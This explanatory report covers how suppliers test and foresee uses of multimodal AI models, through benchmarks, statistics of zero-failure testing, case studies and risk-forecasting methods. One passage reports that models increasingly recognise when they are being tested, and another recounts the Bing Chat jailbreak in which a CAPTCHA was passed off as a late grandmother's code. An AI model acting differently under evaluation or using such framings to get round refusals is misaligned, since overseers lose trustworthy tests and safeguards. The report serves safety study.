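Sometimes the danger is in the scene itself, even though nobody has made an unsafe request. This matters for a product like Aira's, in which the model describes a room to a blind user. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge a situation from a picture, a sound and something a person says.

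The test uses 1,196 scenarios covering physical harm, damage to property, illegal acts and social harm such as exclusion or exploitation. An AI model drafted each unsafe scenario as a set of conditions that together make the situation unsafe, then changed one or two of them to make a safe version. Other AI models generated the pictures and sounds, and people removed scenarios that were unrealistic or didn't match their descriptions. The model being tested only has to classify each scene as safe or unsafe, so guessing would score 50%.

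The eight models in the main comparison averaged between 55% and 65%. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 81% of the scenes with a risk of physical harm but only 44% of those with social harm. It also labelled two-thirds of the legal scenes illegal. Most of these models are old, and newer ones may do considerably better, though Gemma 4 12B, from 2026, averaged 62%.

Luong and colleagues then replaced the pictures with written descriptions, and the models they retested did better. When they replaced the sounds too, the larger models still did better than with the original inputs. A written test therefore tends to overestimate how well a model handles pictures, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the mazes. The models often listed what was in a scene without picking out what mattered. They might mention a "professional office setting" but not that an interview had ended abruptly.

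In a further test, the researchers gave the models the relevant conditions in writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recognised 99.8% of the unsafe scenes, up from 71%, but its accuracy on safe scenes fell by 17 percentage points. Aira's user could be hurt if the model misses a hazard, and she will probably stop listening if it keeps warning her about safe rooms.

### What a test without failures proves

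Suppose a supplier runs 10,000 tests and the model passes all of them. If the model fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

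If a model's true failure rate were higher than about 3 in 10,000, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show it. To be 95% confident of no more than one failure in 10 million uses, on average, the supplier would need about 30 million tests without a failure. The same calculation applies to safeguards. A classifier that catches all 300 bad examples in a test could still be missing one in 100.

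If a model accepts several types of input, the supplier also has to divide its tests among them. Spreading 10,000 tests evenly over the 15 combinations of text, images, audio and video gives each combination about 667. Even if the model passes all the tests for one combination, its failure rate there could still be as high as about 4.5 in 1,000. If the supplier also distinguishes the seven combinations of output, each pairing of input and output gets about 95 tests, and the possible failure rate after a perfect result rises to 3%. Including the five tools and ten settings counted earlier brings the total to 33,600 possibilities, most of which would not be tested.

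The tests are also seldom independent. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each worded in 100 slightly different ways, and the model treats all wordings of a question alike, the supplier has effectively run only 100 tests. A model that passes them all could still have a failure rate of 3%, or 300,000 failures in 10 million uses.

A worse problem is that the tests may not resemble real use. Suppose 1% of a voice model's uses are in noisy places, and it fails in 5% of those uses and in no others. It then fails in 5 of every 10,000 uses, or 5,000 times in 10 million. But if every test recording is clean, the model will pass all of them, whether the supplier uses 10,000 recordings or 10 million. Testing more clean recordings makes the supplier more certain of how the model handles clean audio, but doesn't show how it handles noise.

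The formula also treats failures as accidents, but someone who wants a harmful answer will try different requests until one works. A failure that is extremely rare in ordinary use may therefore not be rare for that person.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They trace this gap to three causes.

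Many tests don't measure what they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can sometimes find the right answer by a shortcut, which makes it look more capable than it is.

Even good test scores may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with a false belief. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. This finding is directly relevant to voice models, because suppliers work hard to make them sound friendly. In another study, on medical use, models with strong test results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

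Finally, the possible uses are too varied for anyone to design tests that anticipate every failure. Red teaming helps because testers can adapt to the model, but what they find depends on who they are, what instructions they get and how much access they have. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team finding no problems doesn't mean the risk is low. Products in other safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet give that kind of assurance for an AI model.

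Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so a supplier may be measuring how a model behaves when it detects one. The commentator Zvi, who reviewed Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, noted that the model recognised tests much more often than earlier models did. He found some evidence that this affected the results and some that it did not.

The evaluation gap doesn't make tests useless. GPT-4o's testing led to a working safeguard against voice imitation, and GPT-Live's showed OpenAI where to concentrate.

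### Testing for kinds of harm instead of uses

A supplier can reply that it doesn't need to test every use. It should instead test the ways a model can do serious harm, which are fewer and more stable than the ways people may use it. Suppliers already organise much of their testing around harms. Google (2026) describes content policies that apply to every modality and cover areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. For the most severe risks, Google DeepMind works through scenarios that could lead to harm and estimates how bad each would be, so that it can deal with the worst first. It admits that these estimates are highly uncertain because there is little past experience to base them on.

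The arithmetic supports this reply. With ten kinds of harm and 15 combinations of inputs, there are 150 groups to test. A supplier could run 1,000 tests in each group, which nobody could do for every deployment scenario. That makes 150,000 tests, fewer than the samples in Omni-UBench. If the model passed them all, its failure rate in each group would be at most about 3 in 1,000 for requests like those in the tests.

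GPT-4o's voice classifier is an example of this approach. It compares the model's voice with the permitted ones, so it works whether a fraudster has asked for an imitation or the model has produced one by accident. OpenAI didn't need to know why the model might speak in the wrong voice. Developers can also add to the list of harms. In 2024 OpenAI noticed early users speaking to GPT-4o as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." Two years later, emotional reliance was one of the categories in GPT-Live's tests.

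However, the approach works best when the harm is visible in the request or the answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, four of the best systems were right about 90% of the time on requests involving crime or fraud, 73% on professional advice that needs a licence, and 55% on sensitive topics such as politics and ethics, where the right answer depends more on the circumstances. The voice classifier's task is easier because whether a voice is wrong doesn't depend on the setting.

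Such tests can miss harms like those in the camera glasses examples. A filter for dangerous material would let a mistranslated medicine label through because it contains no forbidden content. When the wearer asks about a letter on someone else's desk, the model receives the same picture and gives the same answer as it would if the letter's owner had asked. To detect the harm, the supplier would also need to know who was wearing the glasses and whose desk it was.

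## Which uses did suppliers expect, and which surprised them?

Suppliers had written about most of the uses of multimodal models that later made headlines, sometimes years in advance. They were worse at predicting how many people would adopt a use, how they would go about it, and whether the safeguards would hold. Usage studies show what people ordinarily do with the models but are poorly suited to finding the uses that cause trouble.

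### What people do with images and voice

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that multimedia use grew from 2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, with a large spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released a new image generator. Multimedia, one of the study's seven topics, covers making an image, analysing an image, and making or finding other media. The researchers took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Without reading any of the messages themselves, they used software to remove personal details and then a language model to sort each message into one of 24 categories within the seven topics, with up to ten earlier messages as context.

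OpenAI now publishes monthly figures based on the same instructions to the classifier. Using these figures, Rijo (2026) found in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that multimedia's share had reached 8.8% in September 2026. Some countries are well above the average, including Brazil and Colombia, where the share is more than one message in ten, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

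Google's chief executive said in the company's *Q4 earnings call* that nearly one in six queries in AI Mode, its conversational search, used voice or images. This is about twice OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, but Google counts every query that arrives as speech or with a picture, whatever its purpose, while OpenAI's classifier identifies messages whose purpose is to make, analyse or find media.

The classifier also gives each message only one label. If someone photographs a boiler and asks how to fix it, the message may be counted as how-to advice, and the statistics won't show that it included an image. The classifier has no category for speech or live video. But it counts a request for presentation slides or a mortgage spreadsheet as "other media", even if the request involves no pictures or sound.

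A list that OpenAI released in November 2025 suggests that much image use is hidden in this way. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT’s most popular features* (2025) reported that uploading an image ranked first among the ways people use ChatGPT, ahead of searching the web, and that generating an image ranked fourth. The list has no percentages, and OpenAI seems to have ranked product features, not topics. The two results are consistent if most uploaded pictures come with a question that the classifier files under something else, such as tutoring.

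Even the published shares are approximate. On 149 test messages, the classifier's agreement with the majority of human labellers was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with one another less (0.47), but the classifier used the multimedia label more often than they did. The shares also depend on sampling. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) points out that OpenAI's monthly series puts information-seeking at 18.3% of messages in June 2025, whereas Chatterji and colleagues put it at 24% by the middle of that year.

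Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, analysed over 40,000 conversations in which users of Microsoft Copilot had uploaded an image, and found a wider range of tasks than in text-only use. They then compared these tasks with 253 existing benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can perceive something or reason to a fixed answer. Users, however, often wanted the model to produce text, code or data. Benchmark designers had largely missed these uses, even though they are ordinary and harmless.

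*VisionArena* (2024), an earlier collection of 230,000 conversations with image-reading models, surprised its developers in a similar way. Most of the questions required the model to read text in the picture, and many were homework.

There is less evidence about voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people, 69.6% of whom had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Participants spent more time with voice chatbots than with text ones, and the most time with a voice designed to be engaging. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), people who had the engaging voice and could talk about anything used it more for small talk and less for factual questions. The voice's manner therefore seems to affect what people use the model for, and a supplier could not learn this from a list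 of the model's capabilities.

Use also depends heavily on the product and the country. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of use of M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's office assistant, is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as Chatterji and colleagues' paper, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found common uses, such as religious questions and ways to earn money online, that OpenAI's categories merge into more general ones.

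Studies like these would probably not reveal a rare, dangerous use. People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a use that made up one message in a million would happen about 2,600 times a day. It would appear about once in Chatterji and colleagues' sample, under a label such as "analyse an image". The researchers also excluded deleted conversations and banned accounts, where misuse is presumably more common. The public learns about troubling uses mostly from suppliers' own tests, journalists, and users who show others what they have done.

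### Working out where a photograph was taken

OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users image input in September 2023. Its safety document for the release, the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), warned that the model could reveal the location of people who didn't want it known. In tests on public collections of photographs, the model generally could not narrow a location down further than the city. OpenAI took this as a sign that people were less likely to find someone's precise location "via the model alone". It trained the model to refuse several kinds of request about people in pictures, such as naming them or guessing their race, but not requests for their location.

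People did go on to use models to identify places from pictures, and by the end of 2024 this was one of the common requests in VisionArena. The practice became a craze in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could crop, rotate and enlarge a picture while working on it, and search the web for clues. The day after the release, the news site TechCrunch reported that users were giving o3 restaurant menus, street views and selfies and asking it to play GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from a picture. Anyone could do the same with a picture from a stranger's social media account.

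TechCrunch also ran a brief comparison in which GPT-4o, an older model without these image tools, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. But o3 did better on a picture of a purple rhino head on the wall of a dark bar, correctly placing the bar in Brooklyn while GPT-4o guessed a pub in Britain. So o3 was better at locating pictures, but part of the surprise was that so many people noticed the ability at once.

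OpenAI's safety document for o3 did not discuss using the model to identify locations. After reports of this use, the company left the ability in place. It said that identifying locations could help in emergencies, that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information, and that it watched for abuse.

The 2023 warning was right about the kind of harm. The reassurance that came with it was based on a test of one model without tools, so it stopped being reliable once OpenAI had a better model that could search the web. OpenAI would have had to repeat the test with each new model and each new set of tools to keep the reassurance up to date.

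### Asking a chatbot to read a medical scan

OpenAI had also looked closely at medical images before releasing GPT-4 with vision. Medically trained red teamers found that the model could interpret a scan correctly once and wrongly the next time. It could also confuse left and right. Doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the picture shows the left side of the body, and confusing the two could lead to treatment on the wrong side. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for "any medical function".

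By then, the company had good evidence that people would ask medical questions anyway. It had given more than a thousand testers early access, and a sample of their messages from July and August 2023 included requests about diagnoses, treatments and taking medicines.

Another supplier later encouraged the same use. In October 2024 Elon Musk invited users of his social network X to submit X-rays, PET scans and MRI scans to Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Many did, and some posted the answers on X, where doctors and journalists saw them. The answers included serious mistakes as well as correct readings.

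Suppliers' medical warnings became much rarer. The researchers Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou gave successive models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. The share of answers that included a medical disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records, although the company still said it was not for diagnosis or treatment.

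OpenAI foresaw this use in detail. It named the task, tested it, described a typical error and saw early users attempting it. But calling the model unfit for the task does little to stop someone with a worrying scan and a three-week wait for an appointment. Foreseeing a use also doesn't settle whether a supplier should prevent it. Whether the later change of attitude was a mistake depends largely on how accurate the newer models are, and they are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023.

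### Describing the world to blind people

OpenAI expected and wanted its technology to be used to describe photographs for blind and partially sighted people. In March 2023 it began working on an assistant for this purpose with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for these users. The number of testers grew from nearly 200 at the start to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day.

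Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the assistant for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. It gave these warnings because the model had made errors. One tester reported that the model had "very confidently" described a menu item that did not exist.

The testers also asked for descriptions of people's faces: those they met, those in social media posts, and their own. Sighted people get this information just by looking. One tester wrote about how much it meant to have descriptions of family members, including some who had died. OpenAI had treated describing faces mainly as a danger because it was concerned about privacy and bias. After these requests, it began designing a way for the assistant to describe faces without naming anyone. The company had anticipated that the model would be shown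 faces, and it learned from the testers how much some people would lose if the model refused to describe them.

Users also went beyond single descriptions. OpenAI reports that one person used the assistant to navigate a railway system, and that it gave them their location on a map and step-by-step directions for reaching their destination safely. This use is beneficial and impressive, but it is rather close to uses Be My Eyes warned against, because a person following directions through a station relies on them for safety.

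A later study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), suggests that such uses are hard to keep separate. Blind and partially sighted people kept diaries of their use of VisionPal, a similar application. They often began with "What is this?" and then asked about details such as ingredients, instructions or colours. One participant used it to find the entrance to a church, and another to confirm that he was at the right doctor's office. Some asked whether they were wearing a mask correctly. Someone who asks what is in a tin could easily go on to ask whether it contains nuts, and may not remember a warning given when they installed the app.

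### Glasses that put names to strangers

Technology companies had worried about this combination long before multimodal foundation models existed. In 2013 Google said it would not approve face-recognition apps for Glass, its early camera glasses. Ten years later, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 with vision would identify people in photographs and trained it to refuse more than 98% of such requests. Google DeepMind's report on the first Gemini models also discussed surveillance.

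In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that identified strangers using a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a program on a computer picked out the faces. PimEyes, a public face search engine, found web pages with other pictures of the same person. A language model then extracted a name and other details from those pages, and people-search sites supplied home addresses and phone numbers. The results appeared on the wearer's phone. In a demonstration video, the students greeted strangers as though they already knew them.

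The students chose to make their work public by publishing the video, and the news site 404 Media reported on it in October 2024. They did not release the code, and they wrote instructions for people who wanted to remove themselves from the search services the students had used. Meta replied that its glasses had no face recognition and that the same software would work with photographs from any camera. In May 2025 The Information reported that Meta was itself working on face recognition for its glasses.

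Meta's point about other cameras was correct, and it shows why this case is difficult for a model supplier. The language model did not need to recognise anyone, because PimEyes had already done that, so training it to refuse to identify faces would have made no difference. To its supplier, picking a name out of some web pages would have looked like an ordinary request. Each company could have foreseen a misuse of its own product without foreseeing how the products could be used together.

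People tend to notice a stranger holding up a phone at them, but they may not notice a camera in a pair of glasses, even one with an indicator light. The harm was familiar, but the students showed how cheaply someone could build a tool for it from parts already on the market.

### Grok and photographs of real people

By late 2025, every supplier must have known that people would use image generators to undress people in photos. Websites built for this purpose had existed for years, the Australian regulators had named deepfakes as a concern in 2024, and xAI's own usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

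Journalists also reported warning signs about Grok in particular. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that people on X were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that Grok responded with pictures of the women in underwear or swimwear. In August, xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter for The Verge found that it produced a topless video of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

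In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the site with Grok. People used the button, or asked Grok in replies to other people's posts, to put real women and some children into bikinis or sexual poses without their consent. Grok often posted the results publicly, under the original photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the images Grok made over 11 days and estimated that about three million of the images made in that period were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes people in swimwear as well as more explicit pictures, and it doesn't distinguish edited photographs of real people from other images, though even a small fraction of three million would be a very large number.

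Victims, journalists and researchers discovered the problem quickly because so much of it happened in public. On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies. About a week later it announced that it would stop all users from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. By then, several governments had opened investigations or restricted access. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks found that it still sometimes made such pictures, even when they told it that the subject had not agreed.

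xAI did not lack foresight here. It had a rule against the use, months of public reports that people were breaking it, and the technical means to block many of the requests, as it showed in January. It then made the editing easier. The decision to put the tool beside every photograph on a social network probably mattered more than any change in what the model could do, because it gave people a supply of victims and an audience.

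### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the five cases by what suppliers had written, or could have read in the press, before each use became widely known.

| Case | Earliest warning used here | What it missed or failed to stop | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs | OpenAI, September 2023 | web search and image tools; sudden popularity | foreseen in kind, but not in scale or manner |
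| Describing faces to blind people | OpenAI, September 2023 | how much users would value it | foreseen in kind, but not in scale or manner |
| Glasses with face search | Google, 2013 | a chain of separate products | foreseen in kind, but not in scale or manner |
| Reading medical scans | OpenAI, September 2023 | people used it anyway, and suppliers later encouraged it | foreseen and insufficiently prevented |
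| Sexualised edits by Grok | xAI's usage policy and press reports, 2025 | almost everything | foreseen and insufficiently prevented |

Some of these placements are debatable. "Insufficiently prevented" is a harsh label for the use on medical scans, since some people have surely benefited from the answers. The blind testers made their requests during the pilot that OpenAI set up to learn from users, so the company could reasonably count them as a success of its method. The glasses could go in the last group if one thinks Meta should have done more after so many years of warnings.

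None of the cases was a completely unforeseen use. The closest was GPT-4o's unprompted imitation of a user's voice, but that was model behavior rather than a use someone found for it.

In the three cases where suppliers foresaw the kind of use but not its scale or manner, they understood fairly well that a camera could reveal a place, a face or a stranger's identity. They didn't foresee what would happen when someone added a search engine or another company's product, or how strongly people would want the result. A supplier that lists risks by input type could easily repeat this mistake, because a risk that depends on a combination of products doesn't fall under any one input type.

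### Does the record show that suppliers can't foresee uses?

The evidence clearly supports the strict claim that nobody can list every use in advance. Ye and colleagues found whole classes of everyday image tasks that test developers had largely neglected, and someone was able to use a model to find a church entrance without anyone at OpenAI needing to foresee that use. But people often make the claim to excuse a failure to prevent serious harm, and the record supports that excuse much less well. In all five cases, somebody had described the danger or the sensitive ability before most people had heard of the use.

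Suppliers can get too much credit for foresight. If a safety document lists "privacy" as a risk, almost any later scandal involving a camera will seem to confirm it. A forecast is more useful if it is specific enough to act on. OpenAI's warning about locations meets that standard because it came with a test the company could have repeated, and its warning about scans meets it too. A general discussion of surveillance would not have helped Google or anyone else anticipate two students using a face search engine.

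Hindsight can also make suppliers' predictions look better than they were. The GPT-4V system card covers hate symbols, disinformation, dangerous chemicals and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated programs), so anyone looking back for an early warning can find many candidates. A fair assessment would also count the warnings about problems that never appeared. Assessors would then have to separate mistaken warnings from problems that safeguards had prevented, which outsiders usually can't do.

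The CAPTCHA warning came true. About a week after the card appeared, a user showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat refused to read a CAPTCHA from a plain picture, but read it out when he pasted the same puzzle into a photograph of a locket and said it was a special code from his late grandmother. Microsoft had foreseen the use and added a refusal, but had not foreseen this way around it, which would have been hard to guess.

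The five cases are also a biased sample. Journalists write about uses that are surprising, harmful or both, so they are unlikely to cover a use that a supplier foresaw and quietly prevented. This makes suppliers look worse than they are, but the sample also leaves out harmful uses that nobody has discovered, which makes them look better. Grok's edits were easy to count because they appeared under the victims' own posts. If people had made the same pictures in a private app, or with an open-weight model on their own computers, researchers would have had far less to sample, and the supplier might never have known.

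Harmless surprises are even less likely to be documented, because no regulator investigates them and suppliers have little reason to explain why they failed to predict a success. One exception is the image generator behind the spike in ChatGPT's multimedia use in spring 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that it was far more popular than the company had expected, even though its expectations had been high. OpenAI had to delay the feature for free users and temporarily limit how many images people could make. The company knew what the generator was for and had tested it before release, but underestimated how many people would want to use it in the first week.

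## Which methods help a supplier anticipate uses?

A supplier can use risk lists, workshops and language models to think of more scenarios before release. It can then learn what people do with the model from limited releases and usage data. None of these methods produces a complete list of uses. A supplier can also narrow what the model does instead of trying to predict every use, but this takes functions away from people who had good reasons to want them.

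### One instruction, five users

Suppose a supplier plans to release a model that watches a live camera feed and speaks when something changes. The user gives it one instruction: "Tell me when someone comes in or goes out." Five people might use it like this.

| User | What the camera shows | Purpose | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind man | his own hallway | to know who has arrived | visitors |
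| Daughter of a man with dementia | her father's front door | to know if he wanders off at night | the father, his care worker |
| Shopkeeper | the shop floor | to catch thieves | customers, staff |
| Warehouse manager | a packing line | to time the packers' breaks | the packers |
| Abusive husband | the front door at home | to know when his wife leaves | the wife, her friends |

The daughter and the abusive husband can send the model the same instruction and almost the same pictures. They differ in how they will treat the person at the door, which the camera doesn't show. Entries from different rows can also combine. For example, the husband might get a camera pointed at the packing line where his wife works. Five entries in each of four columns give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, though many make no sense.

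### Starting from a list of harms

A risk taxonomy is a sorted list of harms that people have already experienced or imagined. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy, which groups risks by whether they come from a model's inputs, its processing, its outputs or non-technical causes. A company describes its intended use, and a language model picks out the risks that seem most relevant. The company then plans for those risks or records why they don't apply. This suits a deployer, which knows how it will use the model, but a supplier of a general model would first have to think of the use. Bagehorn and colleagues also report no test of whether the language model picks the right risks.

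Another taxonomy, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has seven categories: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, overreliance and loss of human agency, social and environmental harm, and failures of the system itself. For each category, a supplier could consider what harms might arise when a model is used with a camera.

| Scenario | Closest category | Would the supplier find it? |
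|---|---|---|
| The model fails to mention a stranger in the blind man's hallway | system failures | yes |
| The shopkeeper gets more false alerts about Black customers | discrimination | yes |
| The husband tracks his wife | malicious use | the category, but not necessarily the husband |
| The manager cuts pay for long breaks | social harm | only if someone thinks of workplaces |
| The daughter's camera films the care worker all day | privacy | probably not, if the supplier thinks of privacy as preventing leaks |
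| A beekeeper watches the entrance of a hive | none | no |

The beekeeper's use is harmless, so a supplier working from a list of harms has no reason to think of it. If the supplier then considers restricting the camera, it will underestimate how many people would be worse off.

Such lists may give too little weight to malicious use. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared risks that developers had described on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with risks from the research literature and 869 recorded incidents. Malicious use accounted for over 22% of the incidents, 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers'. Many developers had still thought of misuse, since 4% of their 37,401 mentions is about 1,500. The incidents also come from news reports, which favour striking cases, and this may widen the gap.

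Vague risk descriptions may be a bigger problem than missing ones. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which is true but would not have helped anyone foresee that fraudsters would use deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues therefore recommend that every risk description include the situation in which the harm might occur.

Threat modelling, a method from computer security, supplies that detail for deliberate misuse. The analyst imagines someone who wants to do harm and works out each step he would have to take. The abusive husband needs an old phone, a place to hide it and an instruction that the model will accept. The supplier then looks for a way to obstruct each step. For example, the phone could chirp every few minutes while the camera is on, or the model could refuse to report on one particular person.

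The method works only if someone thinks of the husband, and it could easily miss the shopkeeper and the manager, who don't see themselves as attackers. The obstacles also affect everyone else; a phone that chirps all night, for example, would wake the father.

### Workshops

In a scenario workshop, a group imagines the product in ordinary use and follows the consequences. In one method, the Futures Wheel, the group writes a development, such as "every home has one of these cameras", in the middle of a board and adds rings of consequences around it. In another, empathy mapping, the group chooses one person and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. A group that chose the care worker might realise that she would stop sitting down for a cup of tea with the father, in case she looked idle.

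*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people. Some groups assessed a chatbot companion and others a medical system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the groups had a GPT-4.1-based AI assistant that could give hints, refine ideas, sort them and look up real incidents. Five raters with experience in law or AI engineering then judged each idea.

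| Product | Risks listed with AI | Risks listed without AI | Plausibility with AI (1 to 5) | Plausibility without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 96 | 80 | 3.86 | 3.56 |
| Kidney allocation | 46 | 42 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

The assistant helped with the chatbot but made little difference to the number or plausibility of the kidney risks, for which the groups probably needed specialist knowledge. The risks people thought of tended to concern society and the longer term, while the assistant mostly suggested things the model could get wrong. One participant noticed that the group became less critical of the assistant's suggestions when time was short.

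These results are tentative because each combination of product, method and assistance had only one group, so one lively group could account for much of a difference. Govers and colleagues also recruited through mailing lists and posters at universities and companies, not among kidney patients. People affected by a product often know things that the experts don't. OpenAI didn't know how much blind people wanted descriptions of faces until blind testers told it. The camera's supplier could invite care workers and packers, and ask the staff of a women's refuge how abusive partners already use phones and doorbells.

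### Language models that propose uses and harms

Workshops are slow, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses a table whose rows list the people a system affects and whose columns list the ways it can go wrong. Each cell becomes the start of a short story. In the camera example, one might begin: "You are the care worker. The camera reported that the father had gone out when he was asleep in bed. You may be harmed because..." Paid crowd workers and GPT-3 each completed the stories.

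The researchers tried this on five systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a job applicant is qualified. Only 7% of the 4,113 answers were nonsense or described no harm. For the hiring system, the crowd's answers covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and the two sets together covered 13.6. The two sets therefore included somewhat different harms, although combining them also doubled the number of answers, which would have raised the average anyway.

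Buçinca and colleagues told both the crowd and the model how an organisation would use each system's decision, because in early trials without this detail the answers described problematic uses of the system instead of the resulting harms. Such answers did not suit the study's purpose, but a supplier of a general model might want them.

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that reads the prompt a developer is writing and shows news reports about similar incidents. It also has a language model suggest uses, then the people affected by each use, then possible harms. When developers tried the tool with a prompt for detecting toxic text, it sometimes suggested that personnel departments might use the prompt to screen job applicants, which most of the developers had not expected.

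The study tested the tool with 42 Google employees, mostly software engineers and product managers. Each person first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then practised on another product with the full tool, a shorter version or a written guide, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. People who had practised with the full tool listed an average of 2.4 more harms the second time, and those with the shorter version listed 3.0 more. Those with the guide listed about the same number both times. Many participants began by asking how the model might fail, but more of them asked who would use it and for what after they had practised. They still found imagining uses the hardest part of the exercise.

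Raters judged the extra harms no more likely or severe, on average, than the others. But the raters agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the study could have missed a real difference.

These studies counted ideas or asked people to rate them, but did not track which harms later occurred. They show that the methods produce longer lists of plausible harms, but not that a supplier using them would be surprised less often.

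### Releasing a model in stages

A supplier can also learn from real use before a full release, by limiting who gets the model or adding modalities in stages. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o. It released text and image input in May 2024, let a small group of paying users try the new voice mode in July, extended voice mode to most paying users in September and added live video in December.

A supplier could release a camera feature in stages, starting with single photographs, then adding a live feed that the model describes only on request, and finally letting the model speak unprompted. If many people at the second stage ask about the movements of someone they live with, the supplier finds out before the model starts reporting such movements unprompted, and can still withdraw the feature.

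A small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare misuse. Suppose one user in 10,000 would use the model to track a partner. A random group of 200 users, about the size of the Be My Eyes trial when it began, has a 2% chance of including such a person. A group of 16,000, the trial's size six months later, has an 80% chance. Real trials are even less likely to include one, because their members aren't a random sample. Aira's trusted testers, for example, are blind or partially sighted people who want descriptions of their surroundings. Someone who wants to track a partner is unlikely to volunteer for a trial that the supplier is monitoring, and the supplier might not notice the misuse if they did.

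### Learning from usage data

Once a model is in wide use, the supplier can look for patterns in its usage records. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT used categories fixed in advance, which can hide a new kind of use. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, builds its categories from the conversations. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, and a program groups similar summaries. The model then names each group and arranges the groups into broader ones. Analysts see only groups with enough different users, so that they can't pick out an individual.

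Anthropic used its Clio system to analyze a million conversations with Claude. The main uses were ones it would have expected, such as programming, but it found groups of conversations about interpreting dreams and running games of Dungeons & Dragons. Clio also exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Checking conversations one at a time would not have revealed the network, because no single conversation had broken the rules. Anthropic has since used Clio for regular studies of how people use Claude at work.

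The minimum group size protects users' privacy but hides the rarest uses, which may include the most worrying ones. A summary can also leave out the detail that matters. "User asks for alerts when a family member leaves the house" describes both the daughter and the husband, so Clio would probably group them together. Live video makes this harder because someone has to decide which parts of many hours of footage belong in the summary.

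### Learning from incidents

Reports of harm can reveal uses that are too rare to show up in usage data. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a program that helps developers apply past incidents to new products. It compares a product with 2,034 incidents by eight features, including the technology, the setting and the type of user, and by how similar their descriptions are. It then shows the closest matches and suggests how something similar might happen again. For a camera, for example, it might retrieve a case about a baby monitor or a doorbell.

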